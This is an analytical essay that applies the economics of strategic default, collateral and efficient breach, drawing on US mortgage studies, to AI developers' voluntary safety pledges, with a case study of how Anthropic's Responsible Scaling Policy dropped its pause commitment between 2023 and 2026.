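# Strategic default on voluntary AI safety pledges, and whether collateral deters it

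## What strategic default is, and how it applies to a safety pledge

A strategic default occurs when a party that is able to keep an obligation breaks it because breaking it is better for it than keeping it. The term comes from the study of debt. A homeowner defaults strategically if they have the money for the monthly payment but stop paying because the house is now worth far less than the loan. If they stop paying because they have lost their job and run out of savings, that is an inability default.

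The same distinction applies to promises about things other than money, including the safety promises of AI companies. In September 2023, several of these companies began to publish documents on how they would test their models for severe risks and guard against them, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such documents. A company that trains the most capable models is a frontier developer, and its document is a safety framework. A framework usually sets capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer commits to stronger safeguards. Some frameworks have also contained a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or deploying models until those safeguards are in place. Such a promise is a pledge if no law required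 the developer to make it. Developers have since dropped, weakened or failed to carry out some of their pledges. The economics of debt can help us examine whether they could have kept those pledges and what would have made it in their interest to do so.

### Default on a simple loan

Suppose a baker borrows to buy an oven and owes the bank $10,000 at the end of the year. The oven would sell for $4,000 second-hand. With $1,000 in savings, the baker could raise only $5,000 even by selling the oven. A default in this case is an inability default, because no threat from the bank could get the full debt repaid. If the baker has $12,000 in savings and still pays nothing, the default is strategic.

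Hart and Moore (1998), in *Default and Renegotiation*, make the same distinction. In their model, a debtor who could cover the payment from cash and saleable assets but pays nothing defaults "voluntarily", while one who could not cover it defaults "involuntarily". They assume that the debtor can hide or divert all the cash but not the physical assets, and they rule out jail as a penalty. The creditor's right to seize the assets is then the debtor's only reason to pay. They note that if the debtor could divert the assets as well, the creditor would have no leverage.

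The strength of that reason depends partly on what happens after a default. Suppose the oven will earn the baker another $15,000 over its remaining life, more than the $10,000 debt, but the bank could sell it for only $4,000. In Hart and Moore's model, a baker who defaults and can then make a take-it-or-leave-it offer will offer $4,000, and the bank will accept. If the bank makes the final offer instead, it can demand more than $10,000, so the baker does better to pay on time. An asset that would be painful to lose may therefore deter very little if whoever can seize it would rather settle.

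One remedy is to make renegotiation harder. Bolton and Scharfstein (1996), in *Optimal Debt Structure with Multiple Creditors*, found that debt structures that lead to inefficient renegotiation deter default. They are also costly when the default is beyond the manager's control, because a business worth saving may go under. The best structure balances the two effects. Any scheme that takes money from a developer for breaking a pledge involves the same tradeoff. An automatic, non-negotiable loss does the most to deter a developer that could have kept its pledge, but the loss is just as heavy for a developer that could not.

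### The decision rule

For a party that is able to perform, the choice comes down to a comparison. Let *C* be the compliance cost, meaning everything the developer gives up by keeping the pledge, including revenue and position lost to rivals. Let *D* be the collateral, something of value that the developer puts at risk in advance and loses on default. Let *p* be the probability that someone detects the breach and actually imposes that loss. Let *R* be the other losses that follow from the breach, such as damaged reputation and the departure of staff or customers. An able party defaults when

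*C* > *pD* + *R*.

*R* is not multiplied by the probability because employees and customers can react to a broken promise without waiting for a formal finding. It is best read as an average over the possible reactions.

Suppose a developer has promised to hold back a model until certain safeguards are ready, and waiting would cost it $100 million. It expects a breach to cost it $40 million in reputation, staff and customers. With no collateral it saves $60 million by defaulting. Now suppose it has put up $100 million, with an even chance of losing the money if it breaks the promise. The expected penalty is $50 million plus $40 million, or $90 million, and default is still the cheaper course. Rearranging the rule gives the amount that would tip the balance:

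*D* > (*C* − *R*) / *p*.

Here that is $60 million divided by one half, or $120 million. If a breach always led to the loss, more than $60 million would be enough. If enforcement were so doubtful that only one breach in ten led to the loss, the developer would have to put up more than $600 million. A full calculation would also include the cost of tying up the money and the risk of losing it wrongly.

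The rule does not apply to an inability default, because a larger *D* cannot give a developer the means it lacks. The rule also does not settle whether a default is bad, because it compares only the developer's own costs. Harm to others is left out unless a penalty adds it to those costs.

### Hostages and other collateral

Economists sometimes call collateral that supports a promise a "hostage", after the old practice of handing over a relative to guarantee a treaty. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, wrote of "using hostages to support exchange". Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, models a simple version as a game. One player decides whether to trust a second, who can then honour or abuse that trust. The first player foresees that the second would gain more by abusing it and so withholds trust, which leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. Raub then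 adds an opening move in which the second player may post a hostage and will lose it by abusing the trust. Cooperation becomes a stable outcome if the hostage is worth more to the second player than the extra gain from abuse. This is the rule above with certain enforcement (*p* = 1) and no reputational loss (*R* = 0).

A hostage can work without a contract. Raub's example is an employer who pays to train a new employee and fears that the employee will leave with the skills. The employee could sign an agreement to repay part of the training costs if they quit early, or could buy a house near the job, which makes leaving expensive without any contract. Raub distinguishes three effects of such a step: it binds the person who takes it, it may compensate the other side if things go wrong, and it can signal that the person is likely to stay, since someone who expects an outside offer is less likely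 to buy the house.

Raub also points out that the simple game wrongly implies people would willingly post hostages of enormous value, since they never expect to lose them. Real hostages tend to be modest. Bad luck probably explains some of this. If the employee falls ill, the employer's investment is still lost, and a person who might forfeit a hostage through no fault of their own has reason to keep it small. The holder may also contrive a breach in order to keep the hostage. In Williamson's example, a king who loves two daughters equally and must send one as a hostage does better to send the plainer one, because the other side is less tempted to do this. Good collateral therefore matters a great deal to the party that gives it up but fairly little to whoever decides whether it is lost.

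For an AI developer, the hostage would most likely be financial. A deposit is money that the developer hands over in advance and forfeits if it breaks a stated pledge. In an escrow, a third party holds an asset and releases it only on stated conditions. With a surety bond, an insurer or bank guarantees to pay if the party it covers fails to perform. All three need a forfeiture trigger, which is an event defined in advance that causes the collateral to be lost. Unlike a lawsuit, they secure the money beforehand. The threat of damages does little to deter a company that is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for the harm it causes, and the harms that safety frameworks address could exceed any company's assets.

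### Reputation as the penalty

Most safety pledges have had no collateral behind them, so only *R* deters default. The closest parallel in finance is lending to governments, because a creditor has little power to seize a country's assets. *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim* (1988) models governments as repaying to keep a trustworthy reputation, which brings them further loans. Lenders in the model distinguish "excusable default", which follows from bad circumstances that both sides implicitly understood as grounds for paying less, from "unjustifiable repudiation". A government that defaults excusably keeps its reputation, and it never repudiates as long as the short-run gain is smaller than the long-run loss from losing lenders' trust.

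Economists dispute how much the threat of exclusion from capital markets explains repayment. Bulow and Rogoff, as summarised in Niepelt's *Why Do Sovereigns Repay External Debt?*, give more weight to direct punishment through creditors' rights in foreign courts. After several of the debt crises that began with Russia's default in August 1998, countries seem to have regained market access faster than in earlier decades. *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default* treats this as a challenge to the idea that exclusion was the decisive penalty.

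For AI developers the reputational penalty could be weaker still. A government that repudiates its debts has to borrow again from the lenders it failed to pay, while a developer that breaks a safety pledge relies on customers and investors who may care more about how good the next model is. The developer's *R* is also smaller if it expects the next year or two to settle its place in the market, because distrust that builds up slowly then matters little. *Voluntary safety commitments*, a game-theory study of a race for supremacy in AI, found that voluntary commitments led to socially beneficial outcomes in every scenario it considered, provided that the commitments were binding and those who broke them were sanctioned, a condition most existing pledges don't meet.

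### When breaking a promise might be the better course

A strategic default can leave the world no worse off. The theory of efficient breach, which Robert Birmingham introduced in 1970 and Richard Posner made famous two years later, holds that some broken contracts leave everyone better off, or at least no worse off, once the breaking party has paid compensation. *Efficient Breach* (Klass, 2014) gives the example of a seller who agrees to supply goods at $10 a unit. Each unit costs $8 to make, and the buyer expects to profit by $2 on it. A third party with a cheaper production method then offers $13. The seller breaks the contract, collects $13, pays the first buyer $2 in damages and clears $3, instead of the $2 it would have made by performing. The first buyer gets the profit it expected, and the goods go to the firm that can do most with them. If the offer had been $11, the extra $1 would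 not have covered the damages, and the seller would have kept the contract.

The argument works only because the damages equal the buyer's loss, so the seller bears the full cost of the breach. Klass reports that few economically minded scholars would now defend this simple version. Critics object that a promise to deliver is not a promise to deliver or pay, and Brooks, in *The Efficient Performance Hypothesis*, argues that the party who received the promise has the right to choose between performance and payment. *Opportunistic Breach of Contract* (Parisi, Porat and Bix, 2024) repeats a practical objection from earlier work. When detection is imperfect, which the rule accounts for with *p*, damages that only match the loss are too low to deter breach, because the promisor discounts them by the chance of escaping.

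Parisi and colleagues also separate breaches by motive. A seller whose costs have jumped breaks the contract to avoid a loss, while a seller with a better offer breaks it to make a gain. The simple theory treats the two alike, but people respond to them differently. In a laboratory experiment that the article describes, participants could cancel a contract only by agreeing on compensation. They were more willing to negotiate with a partner who wanted to avoid a loss than with one who wanted to make a gain, and they obtained more compensation from the partner seeking a gain, although the amount at stake was the same.

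Developers' justifications for breaking a pledge can resemble efficient breach. *The Voluntary Brake*, a commentary on Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment, reports the company's argument that restraint by one careful developer could leave the world less safe if less careful rivals kept going. If so, keeping the pledge would have been the worse outcome. The argument might be right, but it isn't tested the way the seller's claim is in Klass's example. Because that seller must pay damages, it loses money if it is wrong that the goods are worth more elsewhere, while a developer that pays nothing for breaking its pledge can make its claim without that risk.

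### How a safety pledge differs from a loan

A typical safety pledge has no equivalent of a loan's creditor, who knows what is due, loses money if it isn't paid, and can sue. The pledge protects members of the public, who signed nothing, paid nothing for the promise, and in most cases could not tell whether the developer had kept it. They also cannot waive the pledge in exchange for compensation, so Brooks's remedy of leaving the choice to the recipient of the promise does not obviously apply.

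A company can also change the terms of its own safety pledge, whereas a borrower who wants different terms has to ask the bank. In *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, the companies that signed reserved the freedom to let their approaches "evolve in the future", provided that they explained the changes publicly. There are decent reasons for this, since the science of testing AI models is young and a threshold that looks sensible one year may look misplaced the next.

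A loan has a due date, but many safety pledges fall due only under certain conditions. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes this form of pledge, in which a developer must have certain safeguards in place if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability. The duty begins when a test finds the capability, and the developer typically designs, runs and interprets that test. Even a developer that doesn't cheat can therefore move the due date by months by choosing between two defensible ways of running the test.

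### Ways out of a pledge

These differences give a developer more ways out of its commitment than a borrower has. The simplest is not to do what it promised when the pledge falls due. Another is to do it late, as when a company publishes a promised framework months after the deadline. Lateness saves only part of the cost of complying, but in a fast-moving market, a few months' delay may be the most valuable part of what the developer would gain by not complying at all.

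A developer can also weaken the pledge before it falls due. This saves the same cost as breaking the pledge, but it is not a strategic default because no breach has occurred. A deposit that the developer loses only on breach would not deter this, so the developer would also have to lose the deposit for weakening the pledge.

The remaining exit is an exemption in the pledge itself. A common example is a rival clause, which lets the developer relax the pledge if competitors do not keep a similar one. A developer that relies on such a clause still keeps its pledge, so any criticism should be of how the pledge was drafted. It can be hard to tell whether a developer has used an exemption or broken its pledge. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that xAI, the developer of the Grok models, adopted a rule against deploying any model that lies more than 50%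 of the time on a test called MASK, and a week later released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. xAI used an exemption if the rule already contained that limit, but broke its pledge if it added the limit afterwards.

### Four questions for each case

To tell these outcomes apart and judge whether collateral would have changed them, we need to know whether the party in each case could have kept its promise, what it would have lost by keeping it, what penalty followed and whether it forfeited anything.

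Ability is easier to establish for some pledges than for others. A developer can nearly always stop training a model, so a broken pause commitment is seldom an inability default. But a developer that promises a particular safeguard by a certain date may be unable to deliver it, because the technique may not exist yet. A shortage of staff or computing power is weaker evidence of inability. Hart and Moore count a debtor's saleable assets as well as cash, and by the same reasoning a developer that could have moved people from product work to safety testing was able to keep its pledge. A pause long enough to ruin the company is harder to classify, because the line between very costly and impossible is unclear.

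The compliance cost is usually the least visible of the four, since most of it consists of sales and standing that the developer would have lost to rivals by complying, which outsiders can only estimate. Penalties are easier to observe, though a resignation or bad press may have several causes. Forfeiture, the loss of something the party had already put at risk on terms fixed in advance, is the most clear-cut. A fine that a regulator imposes after a breach is a penalty. It may deter the next breach, but it is not evidence of how a developer behaves when its own money is already at risk.

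## Underwater mortgages in the United States

The house is collateral for a home mortgage, so a borrower who stops paying can lose it. When US house prices collapsed in the late 2000s, about one borrower in four came to owe more than the house was worth, according to *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?* (Ganong and Noel, 2023). Such borrowers are "underwater", or have negative equity. Many commentators feared that underwater owners who could afford their payments would default anyway. Economists have since examined the records of millions of loans to find out how many did.

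### When walking away pays

Suppose a family buys a house for $300,000 with a $285,000 loan. A few years later it still owes $280,000, but the house would sell for only $220,000. If the lender can take only the house, the family gains $60,000 by defaulting, because it gives up a $220,000 house and escapes a $280,000 debt. Moving would cost $8,000, and a bad credit record would add perhaps $25,000 to its borrowing costs over the following years, so the family would still be $27,000 better off. If the house were worth $255,000 instead, the family would gain $25,000 by defaulting but pay the same $33,000 in costs, leaving it $8,000 worse off.

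The decision rule from the previous section applies here, with a compliance cost of $280,000, collateral of $220,000 that the lender is certain to take, and other losses of $33,000. When the house was worth $300,000, the threat of losing it was enough by itself to make the family pay. The lender can still take the house, but its value now falls $60,000 short of the debt. Collateral deters default much less when it is worth less than the obligation, as also happens when a mining or oil company's clean-up bond is too small. A deposit behind a safety pledge could keep its full value and still become a weaker deterrent if the cost of keeping the pledge grew with the developer's revenue.

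The example ignores the value of waiting. A borrower who keeps paying can still default later if prices fall further, and gains if prices recover. *Is There a Puzzle in Underwater Mortgage Default?* (Loewenstein, Willen and colleagues, 2025) describes how economists built this reasoning into models in the 1980s and 1990s. The models still predicted far too many defaults. Some predicted that every borrower at least 25% underwater would default, but even borrowers 50% underwater typically kept paying.

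### How many underwater owners default

Massachusetts had its own housing slump around 1990. In *Negative equity and foreclosure*, Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2008) followed more than 100,000 homeowners there who probably had negative equity at the end of 1991. Fewer than 10% went through a foreclosure in the next three years. Foote and colleagues argued that this was consistent with economic theory, in which negative equity is necessary for default but not sufficient. An owner with positive equity who runs short of money can in principle sell, repay the loan and keep the difference. An underwater owner can't do that, but one with a steady income may still prefer to stay.

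The foreclosures in Massachusetts include people who had lost their jobs, so the strategic share must be smaller than 10%. *Moral and Social Constraints to Strategic Default on Mortgages* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2009) used surveys of American households to study motives. The surveys asked people who knew a defaulter whether that person could have afforded the monthly payment, and the paper estimated from the answers that 26% of existing defaults were strategic. The surveys also asked people about their own intentions. No household said it would default if the shortfall was less than 10% of the house's value, but 17% said they would at a shortfall of 50%, even if they could afford to pay.

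The 26% is a share of defaults, not of underwater owners. If the same share had applied in Massachusetts, fewer than 3% of underwater owners there would have defaulted by choice. The estimate also depends on what people know about their acquaintances' finances, and someone who has just used up their savings may not tell the neighbours.

### Telling "will not pay" from "cannot pay"

Researchers, like the neighbours, have struggled to tell whether a borrower who defaulted could have paid. Mortgage records usually give a borrower's income when the loan began, not when the payments stopped, so many studies used the local unemployment rate as a stand-in for hardship. But this method makes a borrower who loses a job in an area with low unemployment look like someone who could have paid. Ganong and Noel report that earlier studies classed 30% to 70% of defaults as strategic, and argue that errors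 of this kind inflated those estimates.

Even with better data on income, strategic defaults are hard to identify. One test counts a default as strategic if the household could have paid without cutting its other spending. When Ganong and Noel applied this test to a national household survey, 39% of underwater defaulters appeared able to pay, but so did 37% of defaulters whose houses were worth more than their loans. The second group had no negative equity to escape and risked losing a valuable asset by defaulting, so most of what the test picks up is probably error in measuring income and spending. Estimates also depend heavily on how ability to pay is defined. A study of unemployment and default, whose abstract appears on the research blog beSpacific, found that only 13.9% of defaulters had both negative equity and enough assets to make one month's payment.

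Ganong and Noel used the comparison with above-water defaulters to make an estimate. They linked mortgage records to current accounts at JPMorgan Chase, a large US bank, and studied about 87,000 above-water and 53,000 underwater defaults between 2008 and 2015, defining default as three missed payments. They assumed that every above-water default followed a life event such as a lost job, an illness or a divorce. Under that assumption, the fall in income before those defaults indicates how hardship appears in noisy bank data.

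Above-water defaulters' monthly income fell, on average, by an amount equal to 92.8% of their mortgage payment. For underwater defaulters the figure was 87.1%. Among all underwater borrowers, most of whom did not default, it was only 0.9%. If negative equity alone had caused every underwater default, the defaulters' income should have changed no more than that of underwater borrowers in general. If a life event had been necessary every time, it should have fallen as much as the above-water defaulters' income did. The share of underwater defaults that required a life event is therefore

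(87.1 − 0.9) / (92.8 − 0.9) = 94%.

The remaining 6% are defaults that negative equity explains by itself.

They then asked how many of the 94% of defaults that required a life event also required negative equity. After a national fall in house prices, borrowers in cities where prices swing widely are more likely to be underwater, for reasons that have little to do with their own finances. Ganong and Noel used this variation to estimate that being underwater raises the default rate by 43%. This means about 30% of underwater defaults would not have happened without negative equity (1 − 1/1.43). Subtracting the 6% caused by negative equity alone leaves 24% that required both negative equity and a life event, which economists call double-trigger defaults. A life event alone accounts for the other 70%.

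The estimate depends on life events reducing income by the same average amount in both groups of borrowers. An illness that brings large bills but no loss of pay might not show up, which would distort the result if such illnesses were more common in one group. The bank data also do not show which investors falsely claimed to live in the houses they bought, a group that earlier research found more likely to default strategically. The method does find more strategic default in some groups where we would expect it, with a share of 13% among borrowers who missed three payments in a row and 11% to 13% among those who owed more than twice what the house was worth. Such extreme cases made up only 0.5% of defaulters. A separate survey, which asked in detail about setbacks in borrowers' lives, found a strategic share of at most 4%.

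The 6% figure leaves out borrowers who lost some income but could still have paid. If a borrower loses some overtime and could cover the gap from savings, but stops paying because the house is underwater, Ganong and Noel would count this as a double-trigger default. There were probably few such borrowers, since the average underwater defaulter had $1,769 in the bank six months before default, less than two weeks' income.

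A comparison group could also help explain why AI developers break their pledges. If a developer misses deadlines on pledges that cost almost nothing as often as on expensive ones, disorganisation is a better explanation than strategy. If it keeps the cheap pledges and breaks the expensive ones, the cost of compliance is probably part of the reason, although an expensive pledge may also be harder to carry out.

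### What happens when the penalty changes

The family in the example had a non-recourse loan, meaning it could lose only its house. With a recourse loan, the lender can also sue for the shortfall and collect it from the borrower's savings or wages. If the lender were sure to recover the $60,000, the family would have no reason to walk away.

US states differ on whether mortgage lenders have recourse. Brueckner, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Default Costs and Repayment of Underwater Mortgages*, studied some 733,000 loans that ended in a sale or a foreclosure, and 55% of them came from states that allow recourse. The Atlanta Fed's *Did nonrecourse mortgages cause the mortgage crisis* (2010) quotes the economist Martin Feldstein as saying that US home loans are generally non-recourse. Many commentators shared this view and blamed non-recourse rules for the wave of foreclosures.

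*Recourse and Residential Mortgage Default* (Ghent and Kudlyak, 2011) used these differences between states to measure the effect of recourse. A borrower with as much to gain from default as the average defaulter was 30% more likely to default in a non-recourse state. For homes appraised at $500,000 to $750,000, default was twice as likely, presumably because owners of expensive homes tend to have other assets worth pursuing. In the paper's model, a lender can threaten a court judgment either to deter default or to speed it up. Consistent with this, defaulters in recourse states were more likely to hand over the house by agreement, which spares the lender a foreclosure.

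Ganong and Noel, by contrast, found no evidence that strategic default is more common in non-recourse states. They point out that lenders in recourse states very rarely obtain judgments for the shortfall, and that borrowers in both kinds of state gave similar estimates of the chance that a lender would pursue them. The two results may be compatible, because Ghent and Kudlyak counted all defaults, including those of people who had suffered a setback, and the threat of a lawsuit may mainly affect how hard struggling borrowers try to keep up their payments.

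The threat of losing the house seems to affect whether borrowers default. Ganong and Noel cite research on Ireland, where default rates rose after a legal ruling removed the risk of repossession for some borrowers.

Easier terms can have a similar effect. Mayer and co-authors (2014) studied what happened when Countrywide, a large US mortgage lender, began offering generous loan modifications to borrowers who were already behind. According to Ganong and Noel, the study found a one-time 10% rise in new defaults among borrowers who went on to miss consecutive payments. These additional borrowers apparently stopped paying to qualify for a better deal. Above-water borrowers could do the same, so Ganong and Noel's method would not count such defaults as strategic, even though they are if the borrower could have paid. The increase supports Bolton and Scharfstein's point that debts that are hard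 to renegotiate deter default. A developer that could recover its deposit by pleading hardship would have a similar reason to fall behind on its pledge.

### Why most underwater borrowers keep paying

One explanation is that people think default is wrong. In a later version of the survey by Guiso and colleagues, 82% of respondents said strategic default was immoral. In the 2009 study, people who held this view were 77% less likely to say they would default themselves, other things being equal. These answers are hypothetical, and someone who condemns defaulting may feel differently with $60,000 at stake.

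Respondents who knew someone who had defaulted were 82% more likely to say that they would do so themselves. Guiso and colleagues first suggested that default loses its stigma as it becomes more common, since moral views were no weaker in areas with many foreclosures. In the published version, *The Determinants of Attitudes towards Strategic Defaults in Mortgages* (2013), they concluded that people who know a strategic defaulter learn how likely a lender is to sue. If that is right, each unpunished default makes other borrowers more tempted to default, because they see enforcement as less likely. AI developers that see a rival break a safety pledge without consequence could also conclude that enforcement is unlikely.

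Brueckner and colleagues tried to estimate the cost of default in dollars by studying owners who sold an underwater house and paid the lender the difference themselves. The family in the example would have to pay $60,000 for the shortfall and $13,200 for a 6% sales commission. If it did so when it could have walked away, it must have thought that default would cost it at least $73,200. This figure excludes moving costs because the family moves either way.

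Owners repaid 3.9% of the study's roughly 374,000 underwater loans in full, and the rest ended in foreclosure. The sample excludes owners who stayed and kept paying, and sales in which the lender forgave the shortfall. Repayment was more common among people with good credit, rising from 2.1% of loans in the lowest fifth of credit scores to 11.4% in the highest. Among those who repaid, the median minimum cost of default ranged from $28,871 in the lowest fifth to $54,081 in the second-highest. People with good credit have more to lose from default, but they also tend to have more cash, and Brueckner and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the two effects.

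Some of these owners may also not have been underwater. The study estimated each house's value from local price indexes, and such estimates can be far off. Ganong and Noel estimate that a borrower whose loan appears to be 140% of the house's value has an 8% chance of being above water. Only 4% of apparently underwater owners repaid, so quite a few of those who did may have had houses worth more than the index implied. Repayment still rose with equity and credit score after Brueckner and colleagues excluded loans within 5% of the dividing line, but that exclusion would not remove the larger errors.

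Economists have had to assume even larger losses from default to explain why so few people walk away. Ganong and Noel found that a standard model matched their data only if default was as bad as losing a quarter of one's consumption for life, which they valued at $100,000. In other models, the loss is 50% to 70%. Guilt and attachment to a home could account for some of this, but the figures are very large.

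Loewenstein and colleagues think that the models overstated how much people gain by walking away. A family that defaults usually has to rent. Earlier models assumed that rents fell along with house prices, but in the crash after 2007 rents stayed roughly flat. Suppose that renting a similar house costs the family in the example $400 a month more than owning one at the new, lower price. If its credit record keeps it from buying again for seven years, it pays an extra $33,600 in rent. That turns its $27,000 gain into a loss of $6,600.

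When Loewenstein and colleagues held rents steady, a default penalty of 0.7% of lifetime consumption was enough to fit the data. For a household that spends $50,000 a year for 50 years, that is $17,500, compared with $625,000 for a penalty of 25%. Their other assumptions also favor defaulters, who can live in the house for a year without paying, move somewhere smaller, and buy again after about seven years. In data on actual loans, they found that among borrowers already three months behind, an 8.5% fall in rents was associated with a rise of 1.5 percentage points in the chance of foreclosure. A future crash might turn out differently because rents have fallen by about 30% relative to house prices since 2001, which makes renting a better alternative than it was.

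Many homeowners keep paying their mortgages when they owe more than the house is worth, but much of this may be a sensible response to other costs of defaulting. Moral scruples probably also play a part, though nobody has measured well how large it is. An AI developer that breaks a pledge doesn't have to find somewhere else to live, and the mortgage studies don't show whether its managers would feel the same guilt as a homeowner. A deposit worth less than the cost of compliance is therefore less likely to keep a developer to its pledge than an underwater house is to keep a family paying its mortgage.

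## Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. Unlike a homeowner with a mortgage, it put up no collateral that it could lose by defaulting. Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework, and eleven others have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026, before the promise had required it to pause. Whether this counts as a default depends a good deal on the promise's wording, which had already changed several times.

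### The promise of 2023

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Claude 2, the company's model at the time, was at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, or would show early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for the level its models were reaching.

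To decide whether to pause, Anthropic planned to test a model whenever its effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It aimed to set the warning threshold low enough that effective compute could still grow about sixfold before the model became dangerous. If a model reached the threshold before the next level's security measures were ready, Anthropic would stop training while staff examined the result. They might conclude that the test was too sensitive, in which case Anthropic would write a new one, amend the policy and resume training. Otherwise it could resume only after defining the next level and putting that level's security measures in place.

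The policy's one explicit exemption was for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic might then loosen the restrictions substantially after consulting governments. Ordinary competition did not qualify. A footnote allowed the company to reclassify a model as less dangerous if, for example, defences against biological attack had improved, but it could not count the effect of rival models. Anthropic wrote that the danger from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose the same danger.

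Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could support a pause. It reserved the right to change the policy if its board approved the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance. Anthropic expected most changes to be "incremental", such as adding a safety level or modifying a test.

Anthropic described its promise to pause in both stronger and weaker terms. When it announced the policy, it wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, the company called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally".

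### Wider exits in 2024 and 2025

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024. It kept the central promise, reworded as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It also added steps that could make a pause unnecessary. If a model needed level 3 safeguards that were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve quicker or simpler measures that gave the same assurance. If those fell short, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until the level 3 security measures were in place. Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise about finances and now promised only to "set expectations with internal stakeholders"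 about possible pauses.

The most important addition was a footnote about rival developers. Under it, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. This exemption was broader than the one from 2023, which had required an imminent global catastrophe.

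Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. Version 2.1, from 31 March, dropped the commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) also split the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research into two, with heavier requirements for the higher one. Version 2.2, from 14 May, narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered model theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the dangers in question did not depend much on theft by the few employees capable of it. That may well be right, but Anthropic eased the requirement in the same month that it first activated its level 3 safeguards and so had to meet it.

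### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It explained that the old policy had aimed to keep the risk from the company's own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

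In an accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) described how the thresholds had worked in practice. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but an ambiguous result was weak evidence. Federal policy had meanwhile moved towards competitiveness and growth.

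The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own commitments are fairly modest. For example, it will keep safeguards at least as strong as its level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. The more demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop well-resourced states from stealing a model, are now "industry-wide recommendations".

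Anthropic also introduced Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. In each Risk Report, due every three to six months, the company assesses the danger from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. If that reasoning depends heavily on the risk that rivals would pose anyway, the board and the Trust must approve the report. The Roadmap lists goals for security and other safety work. Anthropic publicly grades its own progress, but the goals are "not hard commitments". The company deals with state law in a separate document.

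The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay in some cases. If Anthropic develops a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are as good. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. The old policy started from strong safeguards, which Anthropic could weaken if rivals were careless, while the new one starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic strengthens if rivals are careful or it has a clear lead. When nobody knows what rivals are doing, the new policy favours carrying on, whereas the old one favoured a pause.

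Four revisions followed within five months, all listed in the changelog to version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In April, version 3.1 added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too, and version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4, from 8 July, revised the threshold for AI-accelerated research and reduced guaranteed access to fully unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. None of these revisions restored the commitment to pause, and version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

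### Could Anthropic have paused?

Anthropic justified the change partly by saying that it could not build the safeguards it had pledged. It cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which judged that the highest security standard for AI models was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. But Anthropic had pledged to pause if it did not have the safeguards, so being unable to build them would have triggered the pause, and only an inability to pause would have excused the company.

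Anthropic seems to have been financially able to pause in February 2026. Twelve days before it withdrew the pledge, it announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, and put its revenue at an annual rate of $14 billion. A pause in training would not have cut off that revenue at once, because the 2023 policy provided for customers to keep their access to existing models. A pause of several years might have ruined the company as its models fell behind, but it could surely have survived a pause of some months. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, although no pledge required it to.

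The compliance cost is harder to judge. Anthropic's argument about careless rivals concerns harm to the world, but the decision rule includes only losses to the developer. A long pause would probably have caused both, because Anthropic would have lost customers and researchers to competitors, and with them revenue and influence over safety. We therefore cannot infer from the argument which of the two motivated the company. Its leaders may have sincerely believed that a pause would make the world less safe, but they would have had a strong commercial reason to withdraw the pledge even if they did not.

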